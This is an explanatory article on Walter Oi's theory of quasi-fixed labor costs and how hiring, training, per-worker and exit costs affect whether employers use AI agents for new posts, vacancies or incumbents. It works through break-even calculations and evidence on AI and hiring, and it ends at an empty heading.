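# Quasi-fixed labor costs and which jobs AI agents displace first

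## What quasi-fixed labor costs are

A quasi-fixed labor cost is a cost of employing someone that does not depend on how many hours they work, though the employer can avoid it by not employing them at all. Recruiting and training a clerk costs the same whether the clerk then works twenty hours a week or forty, and so does a flat health insurance premium. Labor economists have used the idea since the early 1960s, mainly to explain why companies in a recession dismiss some workers quickly and keep others. It also bears on the newer question of which jobs AI agents will take over first. An AI agent is an AI system that is given a goal and uses software tools to carry out the steps without a person directing each one. An employer comparing an agent with a person has to count the person's quasi-fixed costs as well as their wages.

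Displacement means that an agent takes over work that a person did or would have been hired to do. Dismissal is the most visible form, but an employer can also let a contract lapse, leave a post empty after its holder quits or retires (non-replacement), or never advertise a job it would otherwise have opened. Non-replacement and unopened jobs do not appear in layoff counts. Quasi-fixed costs considerably affect which form an employer chooses.

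### Labor as an overhead

The idea starts with overhead, meaning costs that a business cannot trace to particular units of what it sells. In *Studies in the Economics of Overhead Costs*, the economist J. M. Clark (1923) observed that the owner of a machine pays for its upkeep whether or not it runs. Workers also need upkeep whether or not they have a job, but an employer who lays them off stops paying for it. On Clark's account, wages look like a variable cost only because employers and workers write their contracts that way, and those contracts leave workers to cover the overhead of staying alive and fit for work. Workers with specialized training have also invested time and money in skills that are useful in only one occupation.

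Clark cared most about the cost to society of leaving people idle, but he also noticed that employers carry some labor overhead of their own. *The Genealogy of the Labor Hoarding Concept* (Biddle, 2014) recounts his description of businesses that kept a nucleus of staff through a depression because rebuilding the workforce would be expensive and because certain key men had experience too valuable to lose. The economist Walter Oi built his 1962 article *Labor as a Quasi-Fixed Factor* on this smaller point. Tom Walker, commenting on Uneasy Money's *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (2016), objects that the narrowing dropped Clark's main argument, which was about employers shifting costs onto everyone else. That is a fair complaint about how to judge layoffs, but predicting what an employer will do depends on the costs the employer pays, which are Oi's subject.

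Oi divided quasi-fixed labor costs into hiring costs and training costs. Hiring costs include recruiting, processing payroll records and contributions for unemployment compensation, and they have no effect on the worker's productivity. Training costs are an investment in making the worker more productive. In the passage that Uneasy Money quotes, Oi also includes less visible items, such as the time experienced staff spend teaching and the expense of trainees who turn out to be unsuitable.

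### Oi's condition

Write *F* for the total cost of hiring and training one worker. The employer pays it at the start and gets it back, if at all, over the years the worker stays. So the natural thing is to turn *F* into a yearly charge, *q*, much as a lender turns a loan into equal repayments:

$$q = \frac{F}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+r)^{-t}}$$

Here *T* is the number of years the employer expects the worker to stay and *r* is the yearly interest rate. Oi (1983), in *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor*, then states the condition for a business in equilibrium:

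$$MVP = W + q$$

*MVP* is the marginal value product, the money value of what one more worker adds to output in a year, and *W* is the yearly wage. An employer hires until the last worker's added output is worth the wage plus the yearly charge. If *F* is zero, this becomes the textbook rule that a worker is paid what their output is worth.

The degree of fixity is the yearly charge's share of the total, *q*/(*W* + *q*). Biddle notes that in 1962 Oi divided *q* by the wage alone. That method gives slightly higher figures for the same worker. Oi (2018) argues in *Fixed Factors* that treating fixity as a continuum makes for a better theory than dividing inputs into fixed and variable.

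In a hypothetical example, a company pays a technician $60,000 a year, spends $24,000 on hiring and training, and expects the technician to stay four years. At 5 percent interest, the sum in the formula is 3.546, so *q* is about $6,770. The technician has to add at least $66,770 a year to be worth hiring, and the degree of fixity is about 10 percent. For a second employee with the same salary but only $3,000 in hiring and training costs, *q* is about $850 and the degree of fixity is 1.4 percent.

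Now the price of the company's product falls by 8 percent, and the value of each worker's output falls by the same percentage. The technician's output drops from $66,770 to about $61,430, which is less than the wage plus *q*, so the company would not hire another technician. But the $24,000 spent on the current technician is a sunk cost, money that no later decision can recover. Dismissing the technician would save $60,000 and lose about $61,430 of output, so the company keeps the technician. The second employee's output falls from $60,850 to about $55,980, which is less than the wage, so the company eliminates that job.

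More generally, if the value of the work falls by a fraction *d*, a worker keeps the job as long as (1 − *d*)(*W* + *q*) is more than *W*, or equivalently, *d* is less than *q*/(*W* + *q*). In this simple setting, the degree of fixity is the percentage fall that a worker hired at the margin can withstand. This is why Oi predicted smaller employment swings for workers with high fixity.

The prediction about turnover comes from *T*. If the technician stays eight years instead of four, *q* falls from about $6,770 to about $3,710, so a company that has invested heavily in its staff gains by keeping them, for example with pensions that are hard to take elsewhere. Oi therefore expected occupations with high fixity to have low turnover. Training budgets alone are not enough to work out *q*, because a modest outlay on people who soon leave can amount to as much per year as a large outlay on people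 who stay. Spending $6,000 on someone who leaves after one year gives a *q* of $6,300, close to that of the technician who stays four years.

### How well the theory has held up

Oi's own tests were indirect. According to Biddle, Oi used figures from one company, International Harvester, to argue that better-paid classes of worker also cost more to hire and train, and then used the average wage as a proxy for the degree of fixity. He compared federal surveys of four industries from 1928 and 1931, before and after the 1929 crash. Employment generally fell less in high-wage occupations than in low-wage ones, as the theory predicts. In a second test, using time-series data, he found that companies adjusted the number of production workers faster than the number of better-paid non-production workers.

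But high-wage workers also differ from low-wage workers in other ways. In a comment published with Oi's 1983 chapter, the economist Ernst Berndt pointed out that production tends to use skilled workers and machinery together. A company that cannot quickly change its stock of machines will therefore change its skilled staff less than its output, even if hiring them cost nothing. Berndt granted that this alternative explanation does not by itself account for exactly when employment turns up or down.

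More direct evidence comes from a 1985 survey of managers at manufacturing plants by Jon Fay and James Medoff, which Biddle describes. At the bottom of a recession, the typical plant employed about 8 percent more blue-collar labor than its output technically required. Half of that surplus was doing other useful work, which leaves about 4 percent that the plants kept without needing it at the time. This suggests that employers do hold on to surplus workers, but the amount is not enormous.

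Oi came to think that company-specific training matters only in large firms with a thousand or more employees. Small firms have uncertain futures and more general-purpose work, so wages make up almost their whole cost of labor. If he is right, two people with the same job title can have quite different degrees of fixity depending on the size of their employer.

### What triggers each cost

Some labor costs besides hiring and training also don't depend on how many hours a person works. Oi followed the usual practice of counting fringe benefits with wages as variable costs, but conceded in a note that health and disability insurance depend on the number of employees and could be counted as fixed. Later work does count them as fixed. The labor economist Daniel Hamermesh separated one-time fixed costs from recurring ones such as health insurance, a leased car and paid sick leave. His scheme,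 which *Long working hours* adopts, also counts the cost of firing people as quasi-fixed.

For forecasting it helps to sort the costs by the event that triggers them, since that determines when an employer can still escape them.

| Trigger | Examples | Once the worker is in place |
|---|---|---|
| A hire | Recruiting, screening, training, output lost while a newcomer learns | Sunk |
| A person on the payroll | Health insurance, a flat tax per head, a liability premium per practitioner | Recurs each year; stops if the job ends |
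| An hour of cover | A night desk, an engineer on call | Continues as long as someone must be available |
| An exit | Severance pay, notice, litigation | Not yet due; ending the job brings it on |

Payroll taxes proportional to pay do not belong in the table. If an employee works 10 percent more hours at the same hourly rate, the tax rises by 10 percent, so it behaves like part of the wage. A tax with a ceiling behaves this way only until the employee's yearly pay reaches the ceiling. Further hours then add nothing to the tax, which becomes a fixed sum per person.

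Cover costs are less obvious because employers often pay them as ordinary hourly wages. A night receptionist is paid for the hours on the rota, however many people call. Clark described the equivalent in electricity supply, where the capital cost of a power plant depends on its capacity and hardly at all on its output. Being available is also a service. Oi gives the example of a secretary who can step in for an absent colleague, an ability that is valuable to the office but isn't measured by typing speed.

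### Two opposed predictions

Before an employer hires someone, it can still avoid every cost in the table. High quasi-fixed costs then make a person expensive compared with anything else that could do the work. Similarly, in Oi's model, firms that find it costlier to monitor their workers face a higher full price of labor and so use more machinery. The model assumes that machines need no monitoring, which is a poor assumption for AI agents. Somebody has to check an agent's work, deal with its failures and answer for it, and the cost of this oversight can offset part of the saving. Still, other things equal, agents should take work first where the fixed costs of employing a person are high and the employer has not yet paid them.

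The prediction about hiring and training costs reverses for incumbents, workers who are already hired and trained. Suppose an agent could do the technician's job for $63,000 a year, including oversight. That is less than the $66,770 a new technician would cost but more than the $60,000 the current one costs. The company keeps its technician and does not hire another when the technician leaves. Clark quotes the economist Arthur Hadley on the same asymmetry among factories, where the price that will draw a new competitor into an industry is much higher than the price that will drive an old one out, because the old one has already paid for its plant.

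How well an incumbent is protected depends on which quasi-fixed costs the job carries. If the technician in the example also receives $8,000 a year of health insurance, the employer saves that money by dismissing the technician. Keeping the technician now costs $68,000, so the $63,000 agent is cheaper than even the incumbent. Unlike hiring and training costs, per-worker costs and cover costs leave incumbents exposed. Exit costs work like training costs. They make an employer warier of hiring, and then make dismissing a worker more expensive than waiting for a resignation.

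The recession evidence probably overstates the protection. Companies keep idle staff through a slump partly because they would otherwise have to recruit and train replacements when demand returns. An employer who expects an agent to do the work permanently would need to rehire only if the agent failed. The protection also ends when the incumbent leaves. Technicians stay four years on average, so about a quarter of their posts fall vacant each year, and each time the company has to decide again whether to spend the $24,000.

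## How to compare the cost of a worker with the cost of an agent

To compare an agent with a worker, an employer needs to know the break-even cost, which is the highest all-in cost at which the agent is still cheaper. The same job can have several break-even costs, because hiring and training costs are sunk once someone holds the job.

### Setting up the comparison

Comparing the two costs requires a common unit of work, because vendors may charge for agents by the task or by the amount of computing, while employers pay most people by the year. A convenient unit is the finished work one person now does in a year, such as 10,000 settled claims for a claims clerk. If the clerk also answers the phone when nobody else is in, the unit should include that too. An agent priced at $3 a claim would then cost $30,000 a year, plus the cost of having someone else answer the phone.

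The next step is to determine the required quality before pricing the agent, because the price depends heavily on it. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) measured how AI models improve with more data, more training and greater size. Each gain in accuracy costs more than the last, and going from good to near-perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than becoming good. They then surveyed 3,778 domain experts about the accuracy particular tasks need. The cheapest arrangement was often partial automation, where the AI does some of the task and people finish it.

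They also find that automation goes further when many customers share one system's development cost. Their data cover computer vision, so the exact figures may not carry over to agents that do office work, but the order of the steps still matters. If the employer needs 99 percent of claims settled correctly and the agent manages 95 percent, the cost of paying people to make up the difference belongs in the agent's total.

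The next step is to total the yearly costs of the worker and the agent. For the worker, *W* is pay, including any payroll tax proportional to it, and *H* is per-worker costs such as health insurance. *F* is the cost of hiring and training, as in Oi's formula, and *X* is the exit cost. Dividing *F* or *X* by *a*, the sum in the denominator of that formula, converts it to a yearly charge. For the agent, *A* is the cost of running it for a year plus a year's share of setup, oversight and insurance.

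Only now does it matter which decision the employer faces.

### Four decisions and their break-even costs

A hypothetical job pays $50,000 and has per-worker costs of $12,000, hiring and training costs of $10,000 and an exit cost of $8,000. The employer expects a worker to stay four years, and the interest rate is 5 percent, so *a* is 3.546.

For a **new post**, the employer has spent nothing yet and can avoid everything. The agent is cheaper if

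$$A < W + H + \frac{F}{a}$$

which comes to $62,000 plus $2,820, or about $64,800. The exit cost is missing because the formula assumes that the worker eventually quits. An employer who expects to dismiss the worker after four years should add about $1,900. The work also has to be worth doing at that price. If it is worth only $58,000, the employer would not have hired anyone, and an agent that does it for $55,000 displaces nobody.

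For a **vacancy after a quit**, the calculation is the same, because the old worker's training is lost and the employer owes no severance. Moving a colleague into the post might halve the training cost and lower the break-even cost to about $63,400, but it would leave the colleague's old post empty.

For an **incumbent**, the employer can save only *W* + *H*, and has to recover the exit cost over the years the worker would otherwise have stayed:

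$$A < W + H - \frac{X}{a}$$

If the incumbent would have stayed another four years, this gives $62,000 minus $2,260, or about $59,700.

A **contractor** usually buys their own insurance and includes it in the fee, and letting a contract lapse normally costs the employer nothing. The break-even cost at renewal is therefore the fee, assumed to be $63,000 a year. Before renewal it can be close to zero, because an employer who has to pay out the contract anyway saves nothing by ending the work early. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), which tracks company spending from 2021 to 2025, finds that some businesses have already replaced workers from online labor marketplaces with AI.

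| Decision | What the employer saves | Break-even cost, four years' tenure | Break-even cost, one year's tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New post | Pay, per-worker costs, hiring and training | $64,800 | $72,500 |
| Vacancy after a quit | The same | $64,800 | $72,500 |
| Contractor at renewal | The fee | $63,000 | $63,000 |
| Incumbent | Pay and per-worker costs, less the exit cost | $59,700 | $53,600 |

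If an agent costs $62,000 a year, the employer would use it for the new post, the vacancy and the contract, but would keep the incumbent. Keeping the incumbent also costs $62,000 a year, so replacing them with an agent would save nothing and add $8,000 in dismissal costs. If a quarter of the staff quit each year, only about 32 percent of the original workers remain after four years, even without layoffs.

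With one year's tenure, the yearly charge for hiring and training rises to $10,500 and the charge for the exit cost to $8,400. The range in which an agent takes vacancies but not occupied posts has a width of (*F* + *X*)/*a*, which grows from about $5,100 to $18,900. High turnover therefore makes it easier for agents to fill vacancies but harder for employers to profit from dismissing current workers, although that protection is worth little to people who will leave within a year. For someone who would stay twenty years, the range shrinks to about $1,400. By this arithmetic, the workers who would stay longest have the least protection, unless their severance grows with their years of service.

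Some direct evidence suggests that companies cut hiring before they cut existing staff. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational companies that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Companies could adopt Copilot more easily during a contract review with GitHub, and they had set their review schedules before Copilot existed, so the timing of the reviews was close to random. A year after the review, companies that had adopted Copilot because of it were hiring 29 percent fewer technical workers per quarter, about 39 instead of 55, while the number of people leaving did not change. Outside hiring of experienced software engineers fell by about 13 percent while internal moves held steady, as one would expect if insiders need less training.

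But Copilot in that period was an assistant, not an agent, and the drop in hiring was less than 0.2 percent of headcount per quarter. A tool that does only part of each job might not justify dismissals even if dismissing people were free. The study is better evidence that firms cut hiring before they dismiss workers than it is for any particular break-even cost.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market of 300 people and 25 firms, where AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Firms follow the incumbent's condition, dismissing a worker when twelve periods of wage savings exceed the firing cost. With a firing cost of two periods' pay, dismissal is worthwhile only if the AI costs less than about 83 percent of the wage. Firms dismissed about 22 people per run when the AI cost 80 percent of the wage and nobody when it cost 90 percent.

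In Fofanah's simulation, when the AI cost as much as a person, about 28 fewer people had jobs than in runs without AI, entirely because firms hired fewer people. When the AI cost 70 percent of the wage, the loss was only about 12, because the cheaper AI led firms to expand and people got some of the new jobs. Fofanah chose stylized parameters and held wages fixed, so these numbers don't describe any real market. Still, the simulation suggests that a break-even cost predicts whether a person or an AI gets a job, but doesn't predict how many jobs there will be.

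### Why savings come in whole workers

The break-even costs above assume that the agent does the whole job. Suppose instead that it does 30 percent of each person's work in a team of ten. Seven people can handle the rest, so the employer leaves the next three vacancies unfilled and saves three times $64,800, or about $194,500 a year. An agent for the whole team is worth buying if it costs less than that per year.

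In a team of one, the same agent frees 30 percent of one person's week. The employer still needs that person for the rest, and saves nothing on payroll if the job stays full-time. Cutting the hours to match would save $15,000 in pay but none of the per-worker costs or the yearly charge for hiring and training. The remaining work would then cost about $71,200 per full-time year instead of $64,800. Quasi-fixed costs therefore make removing a whole position more attractive than trimming someone's hours.

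The number of posts an employer can remove is the agent's share of the work times the size of the team, rounded down. A team of three loses nobody if the agent can do 30 percent of the work but loses one person at 34 percent, so a small improvement in the agent can have a sudden effect on a small team. Li and colleagues estimate that individual firms could profitably automate about 11 percent of vision-related tasks, measured by pay, but because of rounding, a firm saves that money only where the freed time adds up to posts or paid hours that it can cut.

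The employer must also be able to hand the remaining work to someone else. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes jobs by how costly it is to separate their tasks. In a weak bundle, AI takes over some tasks and the job becomes narrower, which reduces employment if customers would not buy much more at a lower price. In a strong bundle, AI makes the worker better at the job but does not replace them. The job of a lawyer who has to know the documents to argue from them may be a strong bundle. An agent that summarizes the documents helps the lawyer prepare, but the employer cannot leave the reading to the agent and give the arguing to a colleague.

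A one-person post is less safe when there is another one-person post nearby. If an agent does half of a bookkeeper's work and half of a receptionist's, the employer can merge what remains into one job. But a worker with a broad job has to be paid for skills that sit idle while they do something simpler. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models how firms divide a sequence of tasks into jobs by weighing this cost against the cost of handing work from one person to another.

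Say the bookkeeper earns $50,000 a year and the receptionist $36,000. If the bookkeeper spends half the year on reception, the employer overpays for that time by $7,000. But having one employee instead of two part-timers saves $12,000 in per-worker costs, so merging the jobs is worthwhile if the hand-offs and retraining are cheap.

Reorganizations like this tend to happen in sudden jumps. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* concludes that the number of jobs changes this way, and that a company may keep its most expert job while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task. A forecaster therefore needs to know how an employer has divided the work among jobs, as well as what share of it an agent can do.

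### Why an employer might wait before hiring

Suppose now that the agent's cost is not fixed, but is $68,000 this year and the employer expects it to be $55,000 from next year on. At today's price a new hire looks cheaper, at the four-year break-even of $64,800. But next year the agent would be cheaper than even an incumbent, so the new hire would last only one year. The employer would pay $80,500 for that year, made up of $62,000 for the worker, $10,500 for hiring and training, and $8,000 for the dismissal. The agent is therefore the better choice now, though leaving the post empty is better still if the year's work is worth less than $68,000.

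The expected price fall gives the employer less time to recover the cost of training, even if displacement isn't certain. If a worker has a one-in-four chance of quitting each year, expected tenure is four years. Adding a one-in-four chance each year that an agent displaces the worker cuts expected tenure to a little over two years. At two years, the break-even cost for a new post rises to about $67,400, before any exit cost.

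Uncertainty about the future price of agents gives employers another reason to delay hiring, because they can still hire later if agents stay expensive but cannot recover training costs if agents become cheap. The 2016 paper *Uncertainty and Unemployment* likewise treats expanding a workforce as a partly irreversible investment. Kuhnen and Oyer (2015) found that, in the market for MBA graduates, uncertainty about how well candidates would fit an industry reduced hiring, and did so more where firing and replacement costs were higher. That uncertainty was about people rather than technology, but employers faced the same sunk costs.

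The kind of improvement the employer expects also matters. In the two-period model of *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a firm can keep its workers' skills up so that they can step in when the AI fails. The firm has less reason to do so if it expects the AI to become more reliable, but not if it expects the AI to do more when it is working.

None of this justifies dismissing incumbents early. At $68,000, the agent costs $6,000 a year more than keeping the incumbent, and an employer who dismisses now and is wrong about prices must spend another $10,000 on a replacement. Yet *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a survey of executives which suggests that some companies are cutting headcount in anticipation of what AI might soon do. A forecast based only on costs will miss those cuts.

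It is hard to say how many employers are holding back on hiring. According to HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, a report by the same two authors found that 90 percent of organizations had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of gains from AI. In the survey for *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), only about 31 percent of managers expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years, while 5.5 percent expected an increase and most expected no change. These percentages don't measure how many jobs are involved.

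The same logic can lead a company to delay deploying an agent. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), Gaurav Tewari of the investment firm Omega Venture Partners compares three choices for a company: deploy AI now, run a limited pilot, or wait. Deployment has a sunk cost, and the installed system captures only a fraction *ρ* of later improvements in AI. Leaving aside what the company learns by using the system, faster expected progress favors waiting over deploying whenever the probability that later adoption will pay off is greater than *ρ*. For example, if adoption next year has a 90 percent chance of paying off and a system installed now would capture half of the progress, faster expected progress strengthens the case for waiting.

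Tewari offers a theory but no data on actual companies. The theory suggests that an employer might reasonably decide against both training a person and installing an agent, and instead get through the year with overtime or a short contract.

### The Human-AI Task Allocation model

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, give the basic comparison a general form, which they call the Human-AI Task Allocation (HAT) model. An organization has a task to assign and a set of people and AI agents who could do it, at various levels of its hierarchy. It divides the task among them to minimize total cost after adjusting for risk. Moving work from a person to an agent lowers that total exactly when

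$$C' + \lambda R' < C + \lambda R$$

*C* and *R* are the person's direct cost and risk, *C*′ and *R*′ are the agent's, and *λ* converts risk into money based on how averse the organization is to risk. Each candidate's cost is proportional to the share of the task it does, so the cheapest candidate gets the whole task unless there is a tie or a constraint. If a rule requires people to do at least a fifth of the work and every person costs more than the best agent, people do exactly a fifth.

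For an agent that does the work of a frontline employee, the direct cost is

$$C' = \frac{K}{n} + M + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta' D \mu'$$

*K* is the fixed cost of developing and training the system, expressed per year (*T* in the paper), and *n* is the number of deployments that share it. *M* is the yearly operating cost. The last term grows with the capability *μ*′ that the work needs and with the number of management layers *D*, at a rate set by Δ′. The agent's risk is a weighted sum of reliability, legal compliance and reputation. A hospital might put most weight on compliance and a consumer help desk on reputation. A person's risk includes errors, absence and turnover. If hiring costs are already spread over expected tenure, including turnover in *R* counts some of the same cost twice.

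The number of deployments can decide the comparison. Suppose *K* is $300,000 a year, other direct costs are $22,000 per deployment, and the agent's extra risk adds $10,000 per deployment. With ten deployments, the risk-adjusted cost is $62,000 each, which makes the agent cheap enough to fill the vacancy in the earlier example but not to replace the incumbent. With five, the cost rises to $92,000, and the agent is too expensive for either job. With twenty, it falls to $47,000, and the agent is cheap enough to fill the vacancy and replace the incumbent.

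Banerjee and colleagues explicitly assume that extra capability costs no more for an agent than extra skill does for a person, and that coordination costs rise no faster for agents than for people with each level of the hierarchy. The substitution condition holds without these assumptions, which determine only how it changes with skill, scale and rank. The paper does not explain how many deployments there will be, how large the risks are or how the task might change. The researchers also assume that the finished task is worth the same whether a worker or an agent does it, so a user of the model has to fix the required quality first.

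Two other simplifications matter more for forecasting displacement. First, the model treats cost as proportional to the share of the task, so it leaves out the whole-worker problem. Second, Banerjee and colleagues assume that switching is practically free when they show that work which has passed to AI stays there as AI costs fall, but hiring, training and exit costs make switching expensive. A forecaster can still use the substitution condition by running it twice, with *C* at $64,800 for a vacancy and $59,700 for an incumbent.

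The model also shows how substitution could peak among middle managers, who are paid more than frontline staff and do less sensitive work than executives. But the peak depends on an assumed balance between pay and sensitivity, so it isn't evidence that agents will displace middle managers first.

All of these calculations assume fixed wages, but wages would change if agents spread widely. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models firms that reorganize around AI agents while the market sets pay and the price of computing power. In the model, agents that know as much as today's routine workers push some people into specialized problem-solving, while agents that know as much as today's experts push some experts back into routine work. Either change would alter the $50,000 of pay in the example. Holding pay constant is reasonable for one employer's decision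 over a year or two, but not for a whole occupation over a decade.

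## Estimating hiring and training costs

The break-even cost for a new post includes a yearly charge for hiring and training. The earlier example assumed an outlay of $10,000, but few employers could look up the true figure. Their accounts show fees to recruiters and course providers, but most of the cost is time recorded as ordinary pay. Colleagues interrupt their own work to train the new employee, who earns a full salary before becoming fully productive.

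### Measuring the cost of one hire

For one worker, the cost is

$$F = R + w_s s + w\sum_{t=1}^{L}(1-p_t)$$

*R* is the cost of advertising, screening, interviews and any formal course. An instructor earns *w_s* a week and loses *s* weeks of their own work to training the new hire. The new hire earns *w* a week, produces a fraction *p_t* of an experienced colleague's output in week *t*, and reaches full output after *L* weeks.

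A hypothetical junior claims analyst earns $52,000 a year, or $1,000 a week. The company spends $2,500 on recruiting. A supervisor who earns $1,600 a week spends a quarter of their time on the analyst for ten weeks, which costs $4,000. The analyst starts at 40 percent of full output and improves steadily to full output over twenty weeks, so the average shortfall is 30 percent and the lost output costs $6,000. The total is $12,500, or 12.5 weeks' pay, and recruiting makes up only a fifth of it.

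That estimate assumes every hire works out. If one analyst in five proves unsuitable and leaves at the end of training, the company has to train 1.25 people for each one it keeps, and the cost per successful hire rises to about $15,600. Supervision adds no cost if the supervisor would otherwise have been idle. Valuing lost output at the newcomer's pay slightly understates the loss because, by Oi's condition, an experienced worker's output is worth more than the wage.

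### What employers report

Economists in Switzerland and Germany have used employer surveys to measure these costs. *Hiring costs and labor market tightness* (Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser, 2018) estimates that filling a skilled vacancy in Switzerland costs an average of about 16 weeks' pay. Search accounts for 21 percent of that, informal instruction by colleagues for 26 percent, and formal training plus the new hire's low initial output for 53 percent. An employer that knows only its search costs could multiply them by about five for a rough total.

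Estimates of hiring costs vary across other surveys. Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker (2012), in *The costs of hiring skilled workers*, found averages of 10 to 17 weeks' pay in Switzerland, depending on firm size. *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* gives a lower average of a little over 8 weeks' pay (€4,700). The last column of the table below converts each figure into a yearly charge, assuming the worker stays four years and the interest rate is 5 percent.

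| Estimate | Cost in weeks of pay | Yearly charge as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, average (*The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany*) | Just over 8 | 4.3% |
| Switzerland, average by firm size (Blatter and colleagues) | 10 to 17 | 5.4% to 9.2% |
| Switzerland, average (Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser) | 16 | 8.7% |
| Switzerland, costliest additional hire (Blatter and colleagues) | Up to 24 | 13.0% |

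The $10,000 in the earlier example was about ten weeks' pay, at the bottom of the Swiss range. Sixteen weeks' pay would be about $15,400, which would raise the break-even cost for a new post from $64,800 to about $66,300 and leave the incumbent's at $59,700.

Averages can mislead because each additional hire in a given period costs more than the last. In the German data, 1 percent more hires raises total hiring costs by 1.3 percent. If that relationship holds over a wide range, a company that uses agents for half its vacancies saves about 59 percent of its hiring costs. Fast-growing companies therefore have more to gain from leaving posts unfilled than their average cost per hire suggests. *The Costs of Hiring Skilled Workers*, a working paper by Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker, reports that costs also vary a great deal by industry and occupation, so a national average is a poor substitute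 for an employer's own numbers.

All of these surveys cover skilled workers. For less skilled jobs, a forecaster can use the formula. Suppose a cashier starts at 60 percent of full output and reaches 100 percent in three weeks, a colleague on the same pay spends a quarter of that time helping, and recruiting costs a week's pay. The total is only 2.35 weeks' pay. But if cashiers leave after six months on average, the employer pays this twice a year, or about 9 percent of yearly pay. That is slightly more than the charge for a skilled Swiss worker who stays four years.

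### Who pays for training

General training makes someone more productive at any employer, while firm-specific training is useful only at the current one. A course in insurance law is general, and learning one insurer's claims software is specific. The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that employers in a competitive labor market will not pay for general training. Once a worker has been trained, other companies will offer a wage that reflects the training, and the employer must match it or lose the worker. So trainees pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting low wages while they learn. An employer can recover the cost of specific training more easily, because no rival will pay extra for it.

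Only the employer's share belongs in *F*. If the claims analyst accepts $850 a week instead of $1,000 during the twenty weeks of training, the analyst contributes $3,000 and the employer's cost falls from $12,500 to $9,500. In practice employers may pay for some general training too. The German survey found evidence that employers there have some power to hold wages down, which would let them recover part of the cost.

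Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, points out that trainees cannot offer their future skills as collateral for a loan, and wages cannot fall below zero. Trainees can therefore pay for instruction only with their labor, and AI can reduce what that labor is worth. Over the twenty weeks, the analyst's output averages $700 a week. If an agent can do the same routine work for half the price, that output is worth only $350 a week. Even with no change in the supervisor's teaching, the total shortfall against the $1,000 weekly salary rises from $6,000 to $13,000, and the total cost of the hire rises from $12,500 to $19,500.

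The employer also risks losing the analyst to a competitor just as the training becomes useful. Ide cites research at a large American company where young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues later wrote better code but were also more likely to leave for better jobs. If that risk shortens the analyst's expected stay from four years to two, the yearly charge on $12,500 rises from about $3,500 to $6,700. An agent could then cost $3,200 a year more than before and still be cheaper than filling the junior vacancy.

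But an employer who trains juniors may avoid an expensive outside hire later. *Hiring Costs of Skilled Workers and the Supply of Firm-Provided Training* found that Swiss firms create 0.7 standard deviations more internal training positions for each additional standard deviation of outside hiring costs. Suppose the analyst has an even chance of moving up into a senior post that would otherwise cost $25,000 to fill. That prospect is worth $12,500 before discounting, as much as the whole cost of hiring the analyst. A forecaster who leaves out this saving will overstate how readily companies give up junior posts, especially where people tend to build careers inside one firm.

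### Hiring of young workers since 2022

If hiring and training costs matter, AI agents and other AI tools should fill vacancies before they replace current workers. This seems especially likely for junior vacancies, because beginners need the most training and often leave soon after receiving it.

The largest body of evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other businesses. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or is already used for. Their main measure is the estimated share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up substantially.

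Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent.

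Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Separations, which include resignations and dismissals, became less common everywhere after 2022, and they fell at least as much for young workers in highly exposed occupations as for other young workers. Pay hardly changed either, and starting salaries for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure. Sunk training costs would produce this pattern, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues present it as a description, not an estimate of what AI caused. They also cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, so existing employees may also have been affected.

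The GitHub Copilot study comes closer to isolating cause and effect. Raymond and Dillon used the near-random timing of contract reviews to compare companies that had reached their review with companies that hadn't. A year after a review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot and hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month, a statistically significant fall. The 29 percent fall in quarterly hiring mentioned earlier, among companies that adopted because of the review, is much less certain because Raymond and Dillon calculated it by dividing the effect of a review on hiring by its effect on adoption. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 61 percent to a rise of about 9 percent.

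The data rule out an increase in separations of more than about 12 percent. Companies advertised fewer technical jobs but took no longer to fill them, so they seem to have wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find them. Hiring of accountants did not fall, though general cost-cutting would probably have reduced it. Raymond and Dillon suggest that companies may have adjusted through hiring because of Oi's quasi-fixed costs or because Copilot made beginners' skills less valuable.

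The average company in the study employed 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6 percent drop in hiring means about 16 fewer hires a year, or 2 percent of the technical staff. Copilot was still an assistant when the study period ended in June 2025. An agent that completes whole assignments on its own could fill more vacancies, and could become cheap enough to displace existing employees as well.

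### Could something else explain the gap?

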